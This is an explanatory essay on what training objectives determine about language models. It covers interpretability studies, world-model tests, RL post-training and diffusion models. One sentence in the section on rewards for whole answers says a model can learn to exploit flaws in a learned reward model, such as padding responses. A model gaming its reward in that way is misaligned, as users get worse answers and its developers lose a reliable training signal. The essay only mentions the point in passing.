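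The two networks had the same objective and the same data, so they learned different algorithms because of their design. The clock algorithm has to multiply its two inputs, which attention can do, while the pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which feed-forward steps can compute easily. Zhong and colleagues then built networks with designs between the two, and found that they switched sharply from pizza to clock as attention became stronger. Wider networks needed stronger attention to switch. Many networks followed neither pattern. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and 6 to 12% of deeper ones, arranged their numbers in circles by a strict test. Others used lines or more complicated curves, which the study did not analyse in detail.

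Two papers from 2025 dispute that the clock and the pizza are different algorithms. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that they are two versions of one strategy, related to the Chinese remainder theorem. On a 12-hour clock, the theorem implies that the remainders after dividing by 3 and by 4 identify the hour. For example, 8 + 6 is 14, which leaves a remainder of 2 in both cases, and 2 is the only hour that does the same. According to McCracken and colleagues, the networks do something similar but less exact. Neurons with the same frequency narrow the answer down to a set of candidates, and the sets for different frequencies have only the right answer in common. They predict that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the size of the clock, and their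 experiments agreed with this.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) re-examined two of the trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. They grouped neurons by frequency instead of examining them individually. In both the clock and the pizza network, these groups formed the same flat disc, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99% of the variation. They concluded that the clock algorithm is possible in theory but does not occur naturally. However, a simpler network that received its two numbers side by side instead of added together formed a torus (the surface of a doughnut) in four dimensions. So the network's design still affects how it represents the sum, even if the disc is a flattened version of the torus.

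Part of this disagreement is about how finely to describe an algorithm. McCracken and colleagues compare the case to a standard method for searching a network of links, which programmers can write with different data structures and still call the same method. If they are right, training on modular addition leads to one general strategy much more reliably than Zhong and colleagues thought. Even so, nobody could have inferred that strategy from the objective, which is only to predict the sum. Researchers found the circles and remainders by analyzing trained neural networks. Memorizing and rotating also remain different algorithms, because they give different answers to unseen sums.

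An apparent difference can also come from the researcher's tools. Earlier studies had found that networks trained to multiply on a clock use a confusing mixture of all frequencies, which suggested a procedure unlike the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces the mixture to a method of analysis designed for addition. A more suitable method shows that the network uses logarithms to convert multiplication into addition. On a clock with seven hours, for example, the powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, and then they repeat. Since 5 is the fifth power and 6 is the third, their product is the eighth power, which is the same as the second, 2. Ordinary multiplication agrees, since 30 is 2 more than 28, a multiple of 7.

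*Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circular arrangement of numbers a robust regularity across studies of modular addition. It cites Zhong and colleagues among its evidence, but most of their networks failed the strict test for circles. So it is still unsettled how uniform these networks are.

### A board that the network never received

Unlike a sum, a text or a game can usually continue in several acceptable ways. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT on records of the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move has to trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Which moves are legal therefore depends on the colours of discs all over the board. Othello-GPT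 received only lists of squares, such as C5 and F4, from 20 million games of random legal moves, without the rules or a picture of the board.

On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To test whether it had memorized games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that began with C5, one of the four possible openings. That copy still made an illegal prediction only 0.02% of the time.

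The researchers then looked for the board inside the network. They trained a probe, a small separate network, to tell from Othello-GPT's internal vectors whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probe got about 1.7% of squares wrong, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

A probe may find information that the network doesn't use, so Li and colleagues also altered the vectors until the probe's output for one square changed to a different colour. If Othello-GPT used this internal board to choose moves, its predictions should change to fit the altered position, and they did. Across 1,000 positions, the new predictions averaged 0.12 errors when judged by the altered board, compared with 2.68 for the original predictions. The method worked equally well for positions that no legal game could reach.

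Othello-GPT is a counterexample to the claim that a system trained only on form cannot have any model of the world. It learned how the squares of an Othello board affect one another, although this world is tiny and the model didn't need to connect "C5" to a physical board.

Li and colleagues found that simple linear probes did badly, and concluded that the network stored the board in a complicated way. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, later found that the probes had used the wrong categories. A linear probe trained to label discs as black or white was right about 75% of the time, but one trained to label them as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent was right up to 99.6% of the time.

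The same study found that the internal board doesn't explain everything the network does. From about the middle of the game, Othello-GPT sometimes computed all the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board, and this became more common towards the end. By then few squares are empty and many of those are legal moves, so a simpler method may be enough to find them. Altering the internal board still changed the predictions in these late positions. Nanda and colleagues therefore suspect that the network contains several parallel circuits. If so, even a single trained network can use more than one algorithm.

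Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the experiment with seven language models of different designs, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They found that all seven learned the board layout and had very similar internal features. The original result is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one network.

### Good directions from a bad map

Accurate prediction doesn't guarantee an accurate internal model, however. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on routes through Manhattan, based on the start and end points of real taxi rides. Each example gave a start, a destination and directions such as "north" and "east". The true map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. They trained some transformers on shortest routes, some on shortest routes with street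 lengths randomly changed to imitate traffic, and some on random walks.

The networks did very well by ordinary measures. Nearly all of their predicted turns were legal. The one trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new start and destination pairs, and a probe of its vectors correctly identified the intersection it had reached in 91% of cases.

Vafa and colleagues use a variant of Connect Four to explain why legal turns are weak evidence. Players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full. They prove that a model whose predictions matched the legal moves exactly in every position would have fully recovered the rules of its world. That result does not extend to a model that is almost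 always right, because such a model may have learned almost nothing about the rules.

They therefore used stricter tests. One measured whether a network treated two routes alike if they led to the same corner and had the same destination, since the same directions should be possible from there. In another, they forced the network off its chosen route at random and checked whether it still reached the destination by legal turns.

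| Training routes | Consistency between routes to the same corner (0 to 1) | Valid trips, no detours | Valid trips, detours at 10% of turns | Valid trips, detours at 50% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 99% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, with traffic | 0.05 | 96% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 99% | 100% | 97% |

Vafa and colleagues also drew the map that best fitted each network's directions. Even the map for the network trained on random walks had streets running in impossible directions and crossing over other streets. When the researchers added errors to correct directions at the network's error rate, the resulting map looked much more like Manhattan, so occasional errors couldn't explain the network's map.

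The detour test is somewhat unfair to a network trained only on shortest routes, since it had no examples of drivers recovering from a wrong turn. The limited training data is a weaker explanation for the network's low consistency. The best way to continue from a corner depends on the destination, not on how the driver got there, so a network that had learned the map should not have needed extra examples to treat two routes to the same corner alike.

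All of these networks were trained to predict the next direction, but those trained on random walks handled detours far better. Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in two versions of Othello-GPT. The version trained on random games passed their tests, while the version trained on championship games usually failed to recognize that different openings had led to the same position. Random data covers many situations that good drivers and good players avoid. It was also more plentiful, with about 30 times as many random walks as shortest routes, so these comparisons don't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. They do show that the same objective can produce a fairly coherent model of a world or a poor one, depending on the data.

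### Orbits without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) did a similar experiment with planets. They simulated orbits using Newton's laws and trained a transformer on the planets' positions, recorded at regular intervals. The transformer predicted orbits accurately, even in solar systems that were not in its training data.

They then tested whether it had found Newton's law of gravitation, which gives the force between a sun of mass $M$ and a planet of mass $m$ at a distance $r$:

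$$F = \frac{GMm}{r^2}$$

Here $G$ is a constant. They trained the network further on a small set of examples that gave the force on a planet at each point of its path. A network that already used Newton's law should need only a few examples to learn this, but this network predicted the forces poorly. A program that searched for the formula that best described its predictions found laws that made no physical sense and changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

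Kepler's ellipses make this result less surprising, because they predicted the planets' positions very precisely without any theory of force. The training objective rewarded correct positions, so a network that had learned Newton's law had no advantage over one that had found another accurate way to extend the curve. Newton's law would have helped with new problems, but the training did not include them.

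*From Kepler to Newton* (2026), which investigates why the failure happens, notes that it occurred even in a transformer as large as GPT-2 trained on as many as 20 billion tokens.

Vafa and colleagues tested how networks extend what they have learned to a new task, rather than looking for information inside them. When they applied the test to Othello, networks tended to group positions by which moves were legal next, rather than by where the discs were. This is compatible with the earlier finding that Othello-GPT has an internal board and uses it, because a network can contain information about the board and still fail to build on it when it learns something new. Anyone who says that a network "has a world model" should therefore specify what the network can do with that model.

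### A shortcut that prevents learning

The experiments so far show how much the objective leaves undetermined, but the objective also affects what a network is likely to learn. In Bachmann and Nagarajan's path-finding task, several arms lead out from a starting point and one of them ends at the goal. Networks learned to follow an arm but not to choose the one that led to the goal.

Networks trained on 200,000 maps learned to reproduce every training route perfectly. On new maps of exactly the same shape, they found the goal about as often as if they had picked an arm at random. Training continued for up to 500 passes on the networks that took less compute to train, in case they would eventually generalize to new maps, but they didn't. A version of GPT-2 that had already trained on ordinary text also failed.

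To confirm the cause, Bachmann and Nagarajan gave the trained networks a random first step. Almost every time, the networks followed that arm to its end, whether or not it led to the goal. The researchers named this shortcut after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unintended cues. In training, the network always receives the correct previous step, which acts as the cue.

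With the shortcut in place, the network has to learn to choose an arm from the first step alone, which is very hard. Suppose that finding the right arm takes five operations in a row, with 10 possibilities for each. If training corrected each operation separately, the network would have 50 possibilities to test. But if training shows only whether the final result is right, and any mistake makes that result useless, the network has $10^5 = 100{,}000$ combinations to test. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove, under certain assumptions, that the search grows exponentially with the number of operations.

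Changing the training signal can remove the problem. One version of the training replaced the correct earlier steps with blanks, so the network had to work out the whole route from the map. The networks usually failed to learn this at all, but on some of the easier maps they succeeded and also solved new maps. They learned the end of the route first and then worked backwards.

The other version kept next-token prediction and only reversed the answer, so the network wrote the route from the goal back to the start. Each step then follows from the previous one without any choice, and even small networks trained from scratch learned the task. The failure therefore came from the objective combined with the order in which the text presented the answer, not from next-token prediction alone. The networks that failed went wrong at the first step because of what they had not learned, so this failure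 is also separate from LeCun's argument about errors that add up.

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that something similar happens with stories. A novelist may invent a character's past before writing the conflict it explains, even though the conflict comes first in the book. A model that is always given the earlier chapters when predicting the later ones may learn to make the ending fit without learning to plan it. They say this conjecture would be hard to test.

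### From small networks to large ones

The modular-addition studies show that networks trained on the same objective can learn different procedures. The taxi and orbit studies show that a network can predict well without having found the true structure of its world. Both conclusions hold whether or not small networks resemble large ones.

Small networks are a poor guide to how often each outcome occurs in a large language model. The network that learned addition modulo 113 was trained on the same 3,800 sums 40,000 times, while a language model is trained on most long passages only once. That network also had a single task, so all its weights could be used for it. Nanda and colleagues warn that larger models use more and larger circuits for harder tasks, and that their own analysis took much manual work even for a one-layer network.

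Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues write that if tiny networks trained on one task really learned unrelated procedures, a large model might contain many unrelated circuits for the same task, and understanding one would reveal little about the others. Beckmann and Queloz think that large models do often run several mechanisms in parallel, which they regard as a major difference from human understanding.

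Researchers have nevertheless found some of the same kinds of structure in large models. Beckmann and Queloz describe an internal feature of Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When researchers strengthened the feature, the model brought up the bridge when answering unrelated questions. This shows that the feature affected its output, much as the altered board affected Othello-GPT's moves. It is much harder to tell whether such features form a coherent model of anything, because researchers have no complete list of correct answers to compare them with. They also still debate how reliably the method behind this result finds features that a model actually uses.

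Some tests for small networks also work on large ones, because they require only the model's answers. Vafa and colleagues gave several language models puzzles about three people sitting in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the whole arrangement. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often gave different answers about which further clues were allowed, and it scored only 0.21 out of 1 for consistency. GPT-4 is long out of date, so its score is weak evidence about current models. Researchers can test newer models in the same way with any task that has exact rules and several ways to reach the same situation.

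## Whether today's models are still trained to predict the next token

Most of the small networks in these experiments were trained on one objective. Companies train a chatbot on several objectives in turn, so "next-token predictor" may no longer describe the result. People also use the phrase in different ways. Some mean that training rewarded the model for matching the next token of an existing text. Some mean that the model outputs a probability for every possible next token, adds one token to the text and repeats. Others mean that the model works internally by guessing which word usually comes next.

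| System | Trained to match the next token of a text | Outputs token probabilities one step at a time | Works internally by guessing likely words |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-gram table | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Base model, such as GPT-2 | Yes | Yes | Depends on the learned algorithm |
| Chatbot with reinforcement learning | Only in some stages | Yes | Depends on the learned algorithm |
| Diffusion model, such as LLaDA | No, it learns to fill in blanks | Not by design | Depends on the learned algorithm |

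An n-gram table guesses likely words from word counts, which are all it contains. Researchers have to look inside a neural network to learn how it works. They have found representations of numbers arranged on circles, representations of an Othello board and, in Claude, curves that track the length of a line. Word frequency can still affect such a network, as it did OpenAI's o1, without being its whole procedure.

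### Example answers

A base model continues text and doesn't treat a question as a request. Kelsey Piper showed this in The Argument with the base version of GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019. Given "who was the president in 1880", GPT-2 continued the sentence with invented details about a president who resigned under fire. When Piper added "answer in iambic pentameter", it wrote about the letters of a Mrs. Taylor. Claude answered the same request with a poem that correctly named Rutherford B. Hayes.

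To turn a base model into an assistant, a company usually starts by collecting prompts, pairing each with a good response and continuing training on the pairs. This stage is called supervised fine-tuning. The loss is the same cross-entropy as before, usually counted only on the tokens of the response. On the web, "What is the capital of France?" might come before another quiz question, but in these pairs it comes before "Paris", so the model learns to give "Paris" a high probability there. The model is still trained to predict the next token, only on different text, though Piper presents this stage as a step beyond next-token prediction.

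Piper's comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of post-training, because GPT-2, which had none, is far smaller and older than Claude. A fairer test compares one model before and after post-training. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Min and colleagues, 2026) lists both sets of scores for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B. The base version solved 79% of GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and 41% of MATH, a set of competition problems. The post-trained version solved 92% and 76%. Test conditions for base models and chatbots often differ, so these gains are approximate. Still, the scores make it hard to accept Piper's claim that almost all of the intelligent behaviour we see in AI comes from work done after pretraining.

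### Rewards for whole answers

Later stages do change the objective. In preference training, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, people compare responses that the model has written and choose the better ones. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each response a score $R$ that agrees with their choices. In the usual formula, the probability that a person prefers response A to response B is

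$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(A)-R(B))}},$$

so a response that scores one point higher should win about 73% of comparisons. The training program then adjusts the language model to write responses that score highly.

If a program can check the answer, no reward model is necessary. A response gets 1 point if its final number is right or its code passes the tests, and 0 otherwise. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends such rewards wherever a task allows them. They take almost no compute, and a learned reward model is only an approximation, with flaws that the language model can learn to exploit. If people tended to prefer longer responses, for example, the reward model might give high scores to padding.

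Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, write the objective for checkable answers as

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}[\,r\,]\Big].$$

Here $x$ is a prompt from a collection $D$, $y$ is a whole response the model writes, $\pi_\theta$ is the model's probability distribution over responses, and $r$ is the reward. When $r$ is always 1 or 0, $J$ is the share of responses that are correct. The formula doesn't contain a "correct next token". A response that solves a problem by algebra earns the same reward as one that uses trial and error, if both reach the right number.

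This objective can conflict with next-token prediction. Suppose that 60% of the web pages that pose a certain riddle give the right answer and 40% give a popular wrong one. A model's next-token loss on those pages is lowest, at 0.67 nats, when it gives the two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Its expected reward is then 0.6. If training changes those probabilities to 0.99 and 0.01, the expected reward rises to 0.99, but the loss rises to 1.85 nats because the model now underestimates how often the pages give the wrong answer.

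The training program still has to turn a reward for a whole response into changes in token probabilities. A common method called GRPO has the model attempt each problem several times and compares the attempts. Each attempt $i$ gets an advantage,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma},$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. If two attempts out of eight are right, each right attempt has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The program then makes every token in the right attempts more probable and every token in the wrong ones less probable.

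Training can also combine reward with token matching. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) compares GRPO with rejection fine-tuning, which uses the ordinary next-token loss but trains the model only on its own successful attempts, selected by a reward.

DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 went through several of these stages. Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, describe how the company first made R1-Zero by applying GRPO directly to a base model, DeepSeek-V3, with rewards for correct answers and the right format. R1-Zero learned to solve hard problems without any example answers in between, and it began to reconsider its own working with phrases such as "wait". It also wrote unclearly and switched between languages, so DeepSeek built R1 in four further steps:

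1. It trained the base model on example chains of thought, including some from R1-Zero that people had corrected.
2. It applied GRPO again, with an extra reward for keeping to one language.
3. It used the resulting model to write about 600,000 examples of reasoning, added 200,000 other examples, and trained the original base model on all of them.
4. It applied GRPO once more, with checkable rewards for mathematics, code and logic and learned reward models for general requests.

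In the third step, R1 learned by predicting the next token of text that a reward-trained model had written, so we can't attribute R1's reasoning to one objective or the other just by listing the stages.

### Predictions and choices

A reader replied to Piper that language models are next-token predictors at every stage of production, and that fine-tuning shifts the probabilities but almost all the information is in the base model. The reader is right about the output. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, agrees that each call to a chatbot's network still returns a distribution over next tokens, and objects only when people treat that as a complete account of the system. Lin adds that post-training changes the same weights that encode the model's knowledge and skills, which means a chatbot is not just an unchanged base model with a filter on top.

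However, the word "predict" fits these probabilities less well after reinforcement learning. When a base model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.7, it is forecasting a text that somebody else wrote, and a large enough sample of such texts can show whether 0.7 was too high. If a reward-trained model gives an answer to the riddle a probability of 0.99, that number is how often the model will write the answer, and it doesn't forecast anyone else's text.

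Piper also asks how a machine that could only produce the likeliest next token could write surprising text on request, as chatbots do. This argument is weaker, because a token's probability depends on what comes before it, and surprising text is likely to follow a request for it.

Outputting only tokens also places little limit on what a system can do, because other programs can treat the tokens as commands. Lin's example is GeneGPT, which connected a language model to online genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a test of genomics questions, while language models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

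Grzankowski, Downes and Forber use the history of Play-Doh to argue that post-training changes what a model is. A company first sold the putty as a wallpaper cleaner. It became a toy after children began to play with it and the makers added colours and moulds. WD-40, on their account, has no such history, because its makers did not redesign it as a lubricant. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber conclude that language models are no longer just next-token predictors, because developers do redesign them, by training them to answer questions and give advice.

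This argument doesn't apply to base models, which are trained only to predict the next token. Because it is about function, it also doesn't settle whether post-training gives a model new abilities. Researchers have tested whether reinforcement learning does.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Yue and colleagues argue that it mostly makes existing abilities more reliable. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If a model has a probability $p$ of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success is

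$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

Suppose a base model has a 1% chance of solving each of 100 problems on any given attempt. It will solve about one problem if it gets a single attempt at each, and about 92 if it gets 256. Now suppose that reinforcement learning raises its chance to 100% on half of the problems and lowers it to zero on the rest. The model will then solve 50 problems whether it gets one attempt at each or 256, so training has made it much more useful but narrowed the range of problems it can solve.

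Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but their base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't explain much of this. The researchers read the base model's working on the hardest GSM8K questions it had solved and found at least one valid solution for 24 out of 25.

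They also found that a model could gain new abilities by distillation, which is next-token training on solutions written by a stronger model. Reinforcement learning did not extend what a model could solve in these experiments.

Other researchers have controlled what a model learned beforehand and found that reinforcement learning added new abilities. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, first taught models to apply individual functions to strings of text. Reinforcement learning then taught the models to combine functions in ways they had not practised, including combinations longer than any used in the reinforcement learning, while next-token training on the same data did not. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) likewise found that adding reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning greatly improved accuracy on combinations of such functions.

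Abdulsalam and colleagues pretrained a transformer to rewrite strings of letters one rule at a time, a task in which they could check every step. For example, if the rules turn "ae" into "c" and "bc" into "a", the model can reduce "bae" to "bc" and then to "a". The model then had to reduce long strings to a single letter within 256 tokens, which was too few for the step-by-step solution on the harder problems. The base model solved none of the 32 hardest problems, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve problems this hard within 16 attempts. It had learned valid shortcuts that were not in its pretraining data, such as turning "bae" directly into "a".

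Rejection fine-tuning improved the model faster at first but then stalled. It trained the model to copy every step of a successful attempt, including invalid ones, while GRPO also made steps that were common in failed attempts less probable. Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar advantage for reinforcement learning when they trained Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, to simplify logic circuits. The base models might have solved more of these problems with a higher token limit, so the experiments are better evidence that reinforcement learning can create new procedures than that it can make new kinds of problems solvable.

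The disagreement is partly about what a model can already do before reinforcement learning begins. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, pretrained small models on word problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. Reinforcement learning made the models more reliable on problems of that length but did not raise pass@128. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could occasionally solve, did raise pass@128 on problems longer than those in pretraining. The models also needed some familiarity from pretraining with a problem's setting, such as a zoo or a school. Reinforcement learning failed to carry skills over to a setting that made up 0.1% or less of the pretraining data, but 1% was enough.

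*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) separates two things a base model may lack: the individual skills a task needs, and the ability to combine them at least occasionally. Qu's task uses two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the sum. Applying F to 48213 gives 82134, and applying G to that gives 12134. The table shows how Qwen3-1.7B did on combinations of two to four operations, depending on what it had practised before reinforcement learning.

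| Practice before reinforcement learning | Solved in one attempt, before → after | Solved within 64 attempts, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, plus 100 combined examples | 6% → 45% | 18% → 48% |
| F and G, plus 300 combined examples | 75% → 99% | 89% → 100% |

The model performed both operations perfectly but never got a combination right, so it earned no reward to learn from. With 100 combined examples, it succeeded occasionally, and reinforcement learning raised both measures. With 300, it was already good, and reinforcement learning mainly made it more reliable, much as Yue and colleagues had found. Another small model, Gemma-3-1B, improved without any combined examples, although it had solved none of the test problems beforehand. It had solved six of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts,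 and Qu traced the improvement to those six.

The formula for the advantage shows why the model must sometimes succeed. If every attempt fails, each reward equals the group's average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They chose 20 problems at the edge of a model's ability, trained the model on a teacher's solutions to them, and then applied reinforcement learning. After three rounds, average pass@256 on competition mathematics was 9.8 percentage points above the base models, compared with 0.5 points below for plain reinforcement learning. Training on the teacher's solutions was again a form of token matching, so this gain came from a combination of objectives.

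Whether an ability counts as new also depends on how many attempts the model is allowed. A softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so a base model could in principle write any solution. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even sampling tokens at random would eventually produce a correct one. If capability means what a system can do reliably, raising a success rate from 1% to 90% adds a capability, even if the base model could already find the answer by luck.

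The experiments used fairly small open models, and Marjanović and colleagues note that companies have not published the training details of comparable systems such as o1 and Claude 3.7. Nobody outside the companies can say how much of a leading chatbot's skill comes from reinforcement learning. But either view in the dispute counts against the everyday argument. If Yue and colleagues are right, next-token pretraining already produced models that could sometimes solve hard problems by valid reasoning. A chatbot can do more than it learned from next-token training if reinforcement learning builds new procedures.

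### Models that fill in blanks

Some developers have also changed the pretraining objective. In 2024, Gloeckle and colleagues at Meta trained models to predict several future tokens at each position. Their model with 13 billion weights solved 12% more problems on HumanEval, a test of short programming tasks, than a comparable next-token model. DeepSeek trained V3, the base model for R1, to predict the next two tokens at each position.

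Diffusion language models make a bigger change. They learn to restore a text from which the training program has removed tokens at random. In "The ___ of France is ___", the model predicts both missing words at once and can use the words on either side of each blank. Nie and colleagues give the loss as

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i\ \text{blank}} \ln p_\theta(x_i \mid x_t)\right],$$

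where $x_t$ is the text with blanks and $t$ is the probability that the program blanks out any given token. The program picks a new $t$ between 0 and 1 each time. Dividing by $t$ gives lightly and heavily damaged texts the same total weight. In a text of 100 tokens, a $t$ of 0.1 leaves about 10 blanks that each count ten times, and a $t$ of 0.5 leaves about 50 that each count twice.

LLaDA, a diffusion model from 2025 with 8 billion weights, starts an answer as a block of blanks. It predicts all of them, keeps the predictions with the highest probability, and repeats the process for the rest. LLaDA showed that this approach could produce a model that follows instructions, but it was weaker than good left-to-right models. Nie and colleagues trained an improved version, iLLaDA, from scratch on 12 trillion tokens and compared it with Qwen2.5 7B, which had been trained on 18 trillion.

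| Test | iLLaDA, base | Qwen2.5, base | iLLaDA, post-trained | Qwen2.5, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 74.8% | 71.9% | 71.6% | 76.6% |
| GSM8K | 81.9% | 78.9% | 89.0% | 91.6% |
| MATH | 38.4% | 41.1% | 56.7% | 75.5% |
| HumanEval | 50.0% | 56.7% | 65.9% | 84.8% |

The base models are about equal, averaging 63.9% and 63.3% across eight tests. After post-training, Qwen2.5 is well ahead in mathematics and programming. Nie and colleagues think this is largely because Qwen2.5 went through reinforcement learning and iLLaDA did not, but they have not tested that explanation. The two models also differ in training data and design, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the training objective.

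A larger diffusion model has since come closer to matching a newer left-to-right model. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLaDA MoE v2*, trained a diffusion model with 30 billion weights that scored nearly as well as Qwen3, which is the same size, on several tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming, using about 65% as many pretraining tokens. Diffusion models may still write less well. *DSL-LLaDA* (2026) compared summaries by models with 7 or 8 billion weights, and AI judges preferred those by the left-to-right models on every set of articles, mainly because they were more fluent.

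None of these comparisons includes the strongest commercial systems, but they show that a model can learn to solve mathematics problems and write programs without left-to-right next-token training. Some diffusion models are weaker evidence for this than others. Dream, which Nie and colleagues also tested, began as Qwen2.5 and so had already learned from next-token prediction. *LLaCO* (2026) describes a hybrid, Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion, that combines left-to-right generation and diffusion in one network. LLaDA and iLLaDA started from scratch, but like BERT they learned only from text, so Bender and Koller's argument about form still applies to them.

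A model can also write in a different order from the one its training required. *Lost in Diffusion*, a 2026 study of errors in diffusion models, found that LLaDA mostly writes from left to right anyway, with reversals of one or two tokens. It first fills in the blanks it predicts with the highest confidence, usually those just after the words it already has.

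## How capability predictions drawn from the objective have fared

Several critics of language models have used facts about training to forecast what future models would be unable to do, and some of their forecasts were specific enough to check. We can't estimate a success rate from the best-known ones, because people are much more likely to keep repeating a forecast that failed badly than a dull one that came true. These cases are more useful for finding out which reasons led to wrong forecasts.

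### Bears and sums

Bender and Koller also tried a real model in place of the octopus in their story. They gave GPT-2 an opening in which Robinson, armed only with sticks, asks a survivalist how to escape from a bear, and printed the first five continuations. In one, the survivalist recommends punching the bear and running to the store. In another, the advice is for Robinson to strap the sticks to his chest and run away. A third begins with the hashtag "#YouCanDoIt". Bender and Koller thought the advice was useless because GPT-2 did not know what the words meant and so could not connect them to reality.

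Bender and Koller tested arithmetic in the same way, with the prompt "Three plus five equals". GPT-2 answered seven, six, ten and five, and once gave no number. They concluded that the problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any system trained only to predict strings of text. They reasoned that such a problem has to be interpreted in a world outside language, in this case the world of arithmetic.

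The arithmetic forecast failed almost at once. In May 2020, weeks before Bender and Koller presented their paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues at OpenAI) described GPT-3, which was trained only to predict text. With a few worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 got every two-digit addition in the test right and about 80% of the three-digit ones. It got only about 9% of five-digit additions right, so it had not learned a fully general procedure. Later base models went much further. Qwen2.5 7B, for example, solved most of the school word problems in GSM8K.

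Bender and Koller discuss a case that helps explain the failure. Java code on GitHub includes unit tests, which pair an input with the output the program should give. They accept that a learner could conceivably get some of the meaning of Java from these pairs if its developers had equipped it to recognize them. Ordinary text contains similar pairs for arithmetic, such as "3 + 5 = 8" in a textbook, which gives two inputs and an output. GPT-3 used such text even though nobody had built in a way to recognize sums.

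The bear example is harder to judge. Current chatbots give sensible advice about bears, but companies train them on more than text prediction, so they are not pure language models in Bender and Koller's sense. The octopus also had only two islanders' messages to learn from. Good answers from chatbots therefore don't refute the story, but they do suggest that GPT-2's bad answers reflected the limits of one small model more than the limits of what text can teach.

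Bender and Koller also considered translation systems that researchers had built from separate texts in two languages, without any translated sentences to learn from. They wrote that if these systems became as accurate as those trained on translations, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but that it might instead mean that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. In that case, their claim about meaning could still be true, but they could no longer infer from a system's lack of understanding that it can't do the task.

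### An object on a moving table

In the 2022 Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Yann LeCun*, LeCun predicted that even a "GPT 5000" would never learn that pushing a table also moves an object sitting on it. He said he believed no text in the world explains this. His prediction rested on a more general view that text contains only a tiny part of what a machine needs to know about the world.

LeCun based his forecast, as Bender and Koller did theirs, on what the training data lacked. He did not object to prediction. In the same interview he called filling in blanks, which includes predicting what happens next, "our best shot" at machine intelligence. When Fridman raised the complaint that such systems only do statistics, he answered that intelligence may well be statistics "of a particular kind".

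Aschenbrenner (2024) wrote in *Situational Awareness* that GPT-4 could reason about this kind of physical interaction "with ease a year later". Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, was arguing that AI would advance very quickly, and the remark is in a footnote listing sceptics' mistakes, but the claim is easy to check by asking a model. GPT-4 is an imperfect test of what text alone can teach, because OpenAI also trained it to accept images.

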